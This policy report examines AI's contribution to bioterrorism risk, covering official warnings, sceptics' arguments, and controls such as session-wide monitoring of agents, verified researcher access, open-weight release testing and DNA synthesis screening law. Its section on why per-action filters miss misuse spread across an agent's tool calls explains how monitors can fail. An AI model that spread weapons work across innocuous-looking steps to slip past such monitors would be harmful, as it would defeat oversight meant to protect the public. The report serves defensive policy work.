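Only one of the cases involved misuse of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This may be because the stronger safeguards on those models worked, because fewer people had access to them, or because Anthropic missed some misuse. The cases are already somewhat out of date as evidence of what the newest agents would add to a weapons project.

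### Warnings from officials

Intelligence services have informants and intercepted messages as well as information from companies, so they may know of attempts that no AI company can see. In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the director general of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026).

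The biological warning was one of many. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) lists AI alongside hostile states, and CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports a warning that AI could supercharge threats from both states and terrorists. *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) quotes McCallum on terrorists "seeking to exploit AI to improve reconnaissance and attack methodologies".

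Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, reports that terrorists are already exploiting AI for attack capabilities. McCallum's quoted words are more cautious. He says terrorists are seeking to exploit AI, which means they may not have succeeded, and his remark about bioweapons concerns what AI could do in future. The press accounts describe terrorists' present efforts to use AI in fairly conventional ways and a possible later change in the biological threat. None of them reports that a non-state group has gained a biological weapon with AI's help.

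A warning from the head of MI5 deserves some weight even without published evidence, since he has access to secret intelligence and good reasons not to reveal it. But outsiders cannot tell whether he was drawing on particular plots or on public evaluations and company reports. If he was relying on the public material, his speech adds no new evidence. Khanna also reports that the MI5 head announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre, which could combine secret intelligence with companies' findings.

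United Nations officials have discussed AI mainly as a general counter-terrorism problem. According to a UN transcript of a Counter-Terrorism Week side event, whose organisers included India, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union, the chair agreed with an ambassador that AI was no longer an emerging technology but "an operational reality". The remark is consistent with what Juelich heard from former Boko Haram members. However, it was not about WMD, and general agreement that terrorists use AI is little evidence of whether they can use it to make such weapons.

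### The sceptics' case

Some terrorism specialists think the warnings go far beyond the evidence. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a May 2026 article in the *CTC Sentinel*, a journal from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many of the feared threats remain hypothetical. It also argues that speculative worst cases have often shaped the debate more than demonstrated use has.

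The article argues mainly from history that terrorists have tended to choose technologies that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and to avoid highly sophisticated ones. Modern terrorism developed partly around dynamite, the telegraph and the steam-powered printing press, which others had invented for other purposes. Biological weapons have almost none of the qualities terrorists have favored. They are difficult to make, hard to test without attracting attention and unpredictable in use, while guns and explosives are familiar and usually work.

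CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from July 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from different reasoning. It predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as the technology becomes part of everyday software, with an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It says propaganda and recruitment are likely to be among the most important uses, because terrorists want publicity and AI makes persuasive text, images and video cheap to produce. This suggests that terrorists would typically use AI much as other people do.

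An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) questions whether AI companies have focused on the right dangers from AI. It urges them to treat conventional threats as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts in terrorism. It also warns that a major attack carried out with AI's help, whatever the weapon, could lead to hasty and heavy-handed regulation.

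Recent evidence of actual use mostly supports the sceptics. Boko Haram's members described using AI in combat and daily operations. The Yemen cell worked on rockets and the Russian freelancers worked on drones. The Montreal case concerns a school.

One weakness of the historical argument is that it describes what most groups do, whereas the danger from WMD has always come from rare exceptions. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, was unlike most terrorist groups in that it spent years on biological weapons when simpler means were available.

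The other weakness is that cost and reliability can change. Dynamite was once new and sophisticated, and terrorists took it up after industry had made it cheap and dependable. If AI and automation made some part of biology as cheap and dependable, terrorists' preference for easy technology would no longer be reassuring. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI is making these weapons much easier to produce. So far, agents have made some computer work much easier, but there is little evidence that they have done the same for the physical work.

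Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, reject both what they call narratives of pandemonium and the naive belief that AI can be perfected into a tool used only for good. They point out that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are highly decentralised, and that many attackers act in their name without direct orders. Anything that makes planning easier is especially useful to these attackers, who have no organisation to plan for them. This is a reason to expect AI to affect small, simple attacks more than the word "cumulative" may suggest. It gives less support to fears about WMD, because lone attackers have the least equipment, money and help.

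### Predictions that could turn out wrong

Warnings that something "could" happen are hard to disprove, and sceptics can dismiss them as hypothetical until it does. To make the question more testable, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Juelich and colleagues, 2026) offers nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI's help may occur. Harvard University's Belfer Center published the paper on 15 October.

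In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the causes. In theirs, Casper and colleagues concentrate on mistakes by governments, AI developers and the companies that distribute models. This draws attention to decisions made long before an attack, which are easier to change than the intentions of an unknown group. They also note that AI developers, in their reports, and the British and American government institutes that assess AI risks now treat such an attack as a credible concern.

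Writing predictions down beforehand prevents people from fitting an explanation to an attack afterwards and believing they had expected it all along. But most predictions about how a first attack will happen can be checked only after one has occurred. A decade without an attack would leave them untested, although sceptics would reasonably count it as support for their own view. A first attack would also provide only one test, and if the predictions all came from the same general picture of the attacker, a single lucky guess could make most of them come true.

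The public rarely gets the evidence needed to check claims about who used AI and whether they used a chatbot or an agent. Investigators would need the attackers' devices or a company's records, and someone would have to publish the findings. Investigators would also have to decide what counts as "AI-enabled". Almost everyone who plans anything may soon use AI, so finding a chatbot on an attacker's phone will not be enough to classify an attack that way. It is harder to determine whether the attack would have failed without AI, and investigators cannot do so from a company's logs alone.

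## Controls on agents, DNA orders and laboratory services

A developer can police a chatbot mostly by checking one answer at a time. A filter checks the user's request and the model's reply, then shows or blocks the reply. This works because a chatbot produces only replies. An agent may read forty web pages, run a dozen programs and move files between them, then report in two sentences that it has finished. Each action can look like ordinary science, and the purpose of the work may be clear only from how the actions fit together.

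In its brief on agents and biological tools, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers monitor agents differently from chatbots. Signs of misuse may be spread across an agent's tool calls, the code it runs and the data it opens, with nothing alarming in any single exchange. Anthropic faced a similar problem with the Moscow purchasing agents, whose requests all looked ordinary.

### Monitoring whole sessions

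A simple calculation shows how much a monitor can gain by following the whole job. Suppose that one session in a million serves a weapons project, and that a certain kind of action is twice as common in those sessions as in legitimate ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

odds after *n* such actions = odds before × 2ⁿ

One such action doubles the odds from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, which is too low for any sensible filter to act on. Ten of them raise the odds to about 1 in 1,000, and twenty to about even. A filter that scores each action separately never calculates odds above 2 in a million.

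The calculation treats each action as independent evidence, but a vaccine researcher who does one of these things will usually do several of the others, so evidence builds up more slowly than calculated. A monitor may still be unsure after hundreds of actions, and then someone has to find out who the user is.

This kind of monitoring mainly protects the planning barrier, because it follows a project from step to step. The developer must keep records for as long as the project lasts, which could be weeks for an agent with saved notes, and customers with confidential research may dislike that. The Forum also expects developers to have trouble finding suitable data to train such monitors.

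Timing matters more with agents than with chatbots because an agent may finish a task before anybody reviews the log, while a filter can hold back a chatbot's dangerous answer. For higher-risk work, the Forum suggests combining logs and human review with restricted access and extra authorisation, which take effect before the agent acts. It thinks safeguards built into individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough on their own.

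### Verified access for researchers

Even a complete record of a session may not show what the work is for, because much of the same biology is used in both medicine and weapons. According to Bettelheim and Owens (2026) in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Anthropic concluded from its misuse cases that protecting such material would require stored data and "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy". Under verified access, a developer blocks certain biology for the general public but allows it for people whose identity and employer it has checked.

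Anthropic has launched its recent models with limits on biological questions that people could misuse, but these limits also cover useful work. In August 2026, the company announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company also said protein design and other research biology were not generally available in its most capable model. OpenAI applies the same logic by giving a small set of approved organisations a model that refuses few requests, GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

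Both arrangements protect the knowledge and planning barriers, and they should work better against outsiders with no scientific post than against specialists. The users in Anthropic's five biological cases were working scientists, so knowing their employers would have revealed little about their intentions. A developer that verifies its users therefore still has to monitor them, though it at least knows whom to ask about unusual activity.

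Some of the experts in Bettelheim and Owens' article would go further and rely on single-purpose research systems, such as AlphaFold, that lack an agent's autonomy. That would avoid much of the monitoring problem. But researchers want agents partly because specialised tools are hard to use, and RAND found that general-purpose agents could often get such tools working. Developers would have to prevent agents from using these tools, against their customers' wishes.

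### Testing open-weight models before release

A developer cannot monitor an open-weight model on somebody else's computer, check who is using it or withdraw it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users could also modify such a model or connect it to other tools in ways that defeat its safeguards. The developer's main decision is whether to release the model, so tests before release matter much more than they do for a model on a company's own servers.

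A refusal rate is informative about a hosted model because the company controls the filters. For a downloadable model, it is more useful to test what the model can do when it does not refuse and has good tools, as SecureBio and OpenAI's other outside testers did with ChatGPT agent. Finding dangerous capabilities would protect the knowledge and planning barriers only if the developer then delayed or withheld the release.

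In the United States, AI companies consult federal officials about such risks voluntarily. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the government to review new models, possibly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful American models for national security risks.

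Such a review would not cover developers abroad. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, which come from Chinese companies and are free to download, both beat the experts' average on the DNA-design and robot tasks in ABC-Bench. An American rule could slow the spread of new abilities but could not remove those already available. This is one reason many specialists want controls that work whichever model a person uses.

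### Screening DNA orders

Synthesis screening is the most developed of these controls. A company that makes DNA to order compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening protects the execution barrier where a design on a computer becomes a physical material.

Screening of DNA orders in the United States was voluntary for most of its history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a series of reactive steps by companies and the government that began after scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002. Screening software followed in the mid-2000s. In 2009 several manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders.

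In June 2026, a large group of scientists, executives and former officials called on Congress to make screening compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise their open letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it. So did the head of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the study in which AI agents' research papers failed review.

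The signatories called the evidence on present-day risk from AI "genuinely mixed" and said the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. They also asked manufacturers to keep records of orders so that investigators could trace a threat that the initial screening had missed. They expected that knowing orders could be traced would deter misuse.

Some signatories also had commercial reasons to sign. A manufacturer that already pays for screening gains if its competitors have to pay too, and an AI company may prefer rules for another industry to rules for its own. Neither motive makes the argument wrong. The range of signatories is better evidence that screening is politically acceptable than that it works.

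### What American law requires

NSTM-6, a policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026, will require anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. It takes effect in stages and applies in full from October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

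To qualify, a supplier must send orders to a verified screening service, confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must not run jobs that a verified service has not authorised, because a laboratory with its own machine no longer has to order from a manufacturer that could check the request.

CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they complied. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set the standards, check screening services against them, and test screeners and suppliers with mock attacks.

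A recipient that breaks the rules can immediately lose its funding and be barred from new federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. According to NTI, the policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the American law against defrauding the government.

All of these duties depend on federal money. Private laboratories, companies and individuals may buy from anyone, and a supplier that serves only them does not have to screen. Many suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone, which the policy encourages but does not require. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide.

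Only Congress can impose a requirement on the whole market. In January, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding regulations. DNA manufacturers would have to screen orders and customers, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). The House has a similar bill. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in 2027, with rules to follow within a year.

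California's public universities already face extra requirements when they buy synthetic DNA, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* page, and a state bill would extend similar duties more widely. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist by one of the open letter's signatories, credits California for acting but argues for a single federal standard with audits and penalties, because differing state rules would be hard to administer.

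### Europe and Britain

The European Commission proposed a regulation, the European Biotech Act, in December 2025, partly because national screening rules were "divergent or absent", according to the text published by the Council of the EU. The proposal would control a list of sensitive technologies and synthetic sequences. EESC (2026), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, wants the EU to go further and license recipients, as it does for chemicals that can be turned into illegal drugs.

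None of this binds anyone until the Council and the European Parliament both agree to it, according to the Parliament's summary, *European Biotech Act*. Health ministers held only a first debate on the regulation in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The position they adopted that day was on a separate, accompanying directive.

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is voluntary and covers everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in the country. By August 2026 ministers were considering a law, and one option was to add screening to existing legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

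| | Binding duty | Voluntary or still proposed |
|---|---|---|
| United States (November 2026) | Federally funded buyers must use certified suppliers, in full from October 2027 | Screening of orders from private buyers; bills in both houses of Congress |
| European Union (June 2026) | No common duty; national rules differ or do not exist | European Biotech Act |
| United Kingdom (August 2026) | No specific duty to screen | Government guidance; possible legislation |

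### Contract and remote laboratories

A contract laboratory runs experiments for paying customers. A remote or "cloud" laboratory lets customers send instructions to automated equipment over the internet. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to further reduce the expertise a user needs as more of these services open up, since an agent could plan the work and a laboratory could carry it out.

Customer checks would protect the execution barrier here much as they do for DNA. The laboratory would confirm who the customer is, ask what the work is for and have a biosafety specialist review unusual requests. It may be better able to judge than a DNA manufacturer because it knows what the customer wants to do with the material. The Ginkgo project shows that an automated process could include such a check, since a program there already rejected experiments the robots could not run. Judging whether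 an experiment is safe is much harder than judging whether robots can run it, and commercial clients often want to reveal as little as possible about their research.

The American policy regulates purchases of DNA, RNA and synthesis machines, so it does not by itself require laboratories to check their customers. A co-founder of Emerald Cloud Lab, a remote laboratory company, signed the open letter, but its signatories asked only for checks on DNA orders and equipment. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat synthesis screening and laboratory regulation as two parts of prevention. That seems sensible, because a customer can buy a finished experiment as well as the materials for one.

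### Why physical checks may matter more as agents improve

The argument for concentrating on physical checks starts from the three barriers. If a project has to clear all of them, and the chances are independent, then

chance of success = knowledge × planning × execution

In an invented example, a group might have a 10% chance of clearing the knowledge barrier, 20% for planning and 5% for execution. Its overall chance of success is 0.1%. A check on materials that halves the chance of successful execution lowers this to 0.05%, which prevents one success in every 2,000 attempts.

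If agents raise the first two figures to 90% each but don't change the figure for execution, the chance of success becomes about 4%, and the same check lowers it to 2%. The check then prevents about one success in every 50 attempts, 40 times as many as before. It still halves the chance of success, but it prevents more successes because fewer projects fail for other reasons.

By the same arithmetic, safeguards in the models are still useful. A safeguard that held the knowledge figure at 10% would cut the 4% to less than 0.5%, but only for people who used a model with that safeguard, whereas a DNA manufacturer can check every order it receives. This difference matters more as capable open-weight models spread.

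Physical checks can also weaken. Agents may get better at design. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening tools detect some AI-altered sequences of concern but will need continual updating. NTI wants NIST to test screening services against AI-designed sequences for this reason. Agents might also make laboratory work easier, though there is little evidence so far that they do so for beginners.

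Governments have long controlled fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons, which sets a precedent for screening DNA orders. Biology has no ingredient as scarce as enriched uranium, so DNA screening cannot be as strong a control. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, calls screening necessary but only one method among many, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*.

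A RAND report from August 2026 proposes nine measures to limit access to information and materials, detect misuse early and deter it. Steph Guerra, its lead author, told Owens that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, and that the threat required a "layered system". Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Two filters on the same model may both miss a well-disguised request, but a laboratory's customer check relies on different evidence.

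### Costs to medicine and small laboratories

Because misuse is rare, nearly everyone these controls stop will be innocent. If a filter caught 95% of harmful biology sessions and wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate ones, then among a million sessions, ten of them harmful, it would stop nine or ten harmful sessions and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Some of the people blocked would be working on vaccines or cancer drugs, which require the same knowledge of viruses and proteins that worries the developers.

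In reply, Guerra proposes giving legitimate scientists access in tiers. She wants large new projects to produce the biological data needed to cure diseases, but would let only those scientists use the data that is easiest to misuse. If verification cleared nine in ten of the legitimate users the filter stopped, the 10,000 blocked sessions would fall to 1,000. This would suit a professor at a well-known university, but a student, an independent researcher or a new company may find it much harder to prove their legitimacy. Developers will also have to decide what evidence to accept from countries whose institutions they do not know.

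王 reports that Kevin Esvelt welcomed the American policy on DNA screening but expects it to create a great deal of work for biosafety officers. Large universities have staff for this, while a small laboratory may have one person who does it part-time. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move to verified screening real progress but worried that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. If NIST verifies screening services slowly, funded researchers will have fewer qualified suppliers to buy from.

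In *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) cite a British estimate that screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect a broadly similar result in the United States. Free screening software has already made compliance cheaper. In February, a British minister told Parliament that the science department had invited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to present its own cost-benefit analysis (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026).

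With a benefit-cost ratio of 3.5, the benefits could be 70% lower and still exceed the costs. But most of the benefit comes from preventing an event that has never happened, and estimates of such a small probability can easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The ratio also covers society as a whole, whereas a small manufacturer pays for its own screening and everyone shares the benefit.

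Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also warns of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Franz and colleagues answer that a uniform standard makes this less likely and stops careful firms from losing business to careless ones. How far this holds depends on what the standard requires. It would help small firms if any competent supplier could meet it with free software, but costly audits could drive them out.

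In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out the goals of their organisation, Sentinel Bio. It wants more than 80% of DNA suppliers and benchtop manufacturers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate buyers to face little cost or delay. Stricter checks usually delay more honest customers, so it is useful to measure both screening and ease of access.

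### Uneven coverage between countries

Gronvall also objects that the American policy applies only in the United States, while DNA manufacturers and their customers are spread around the world. The British and European proposals are at earlier stages, and many countries have nothing comparable.

Hopkins expects the size of the American market to help. If foreign suppliers must screen to sell to American researchers, many may find it easier to screen all their customers, and screening could spread without a treaty. She also recommends using government purchasing rules, and aligning national requirements with international standards so that suppliers do not have to satisfy several systems.

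This is plausible for large exporters. But suppliers with no American customers have no reason to change, and as long as the policy covers only federally funded buyers, some suppliers in the United States have little reason to either. Reaching Sentinel Bio's target will therefore probably take laws in other countries.

Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations for a pandemic. Unlike screening, these do not depend on every supplier's cooperation, and they would also help in a natural outbreak.
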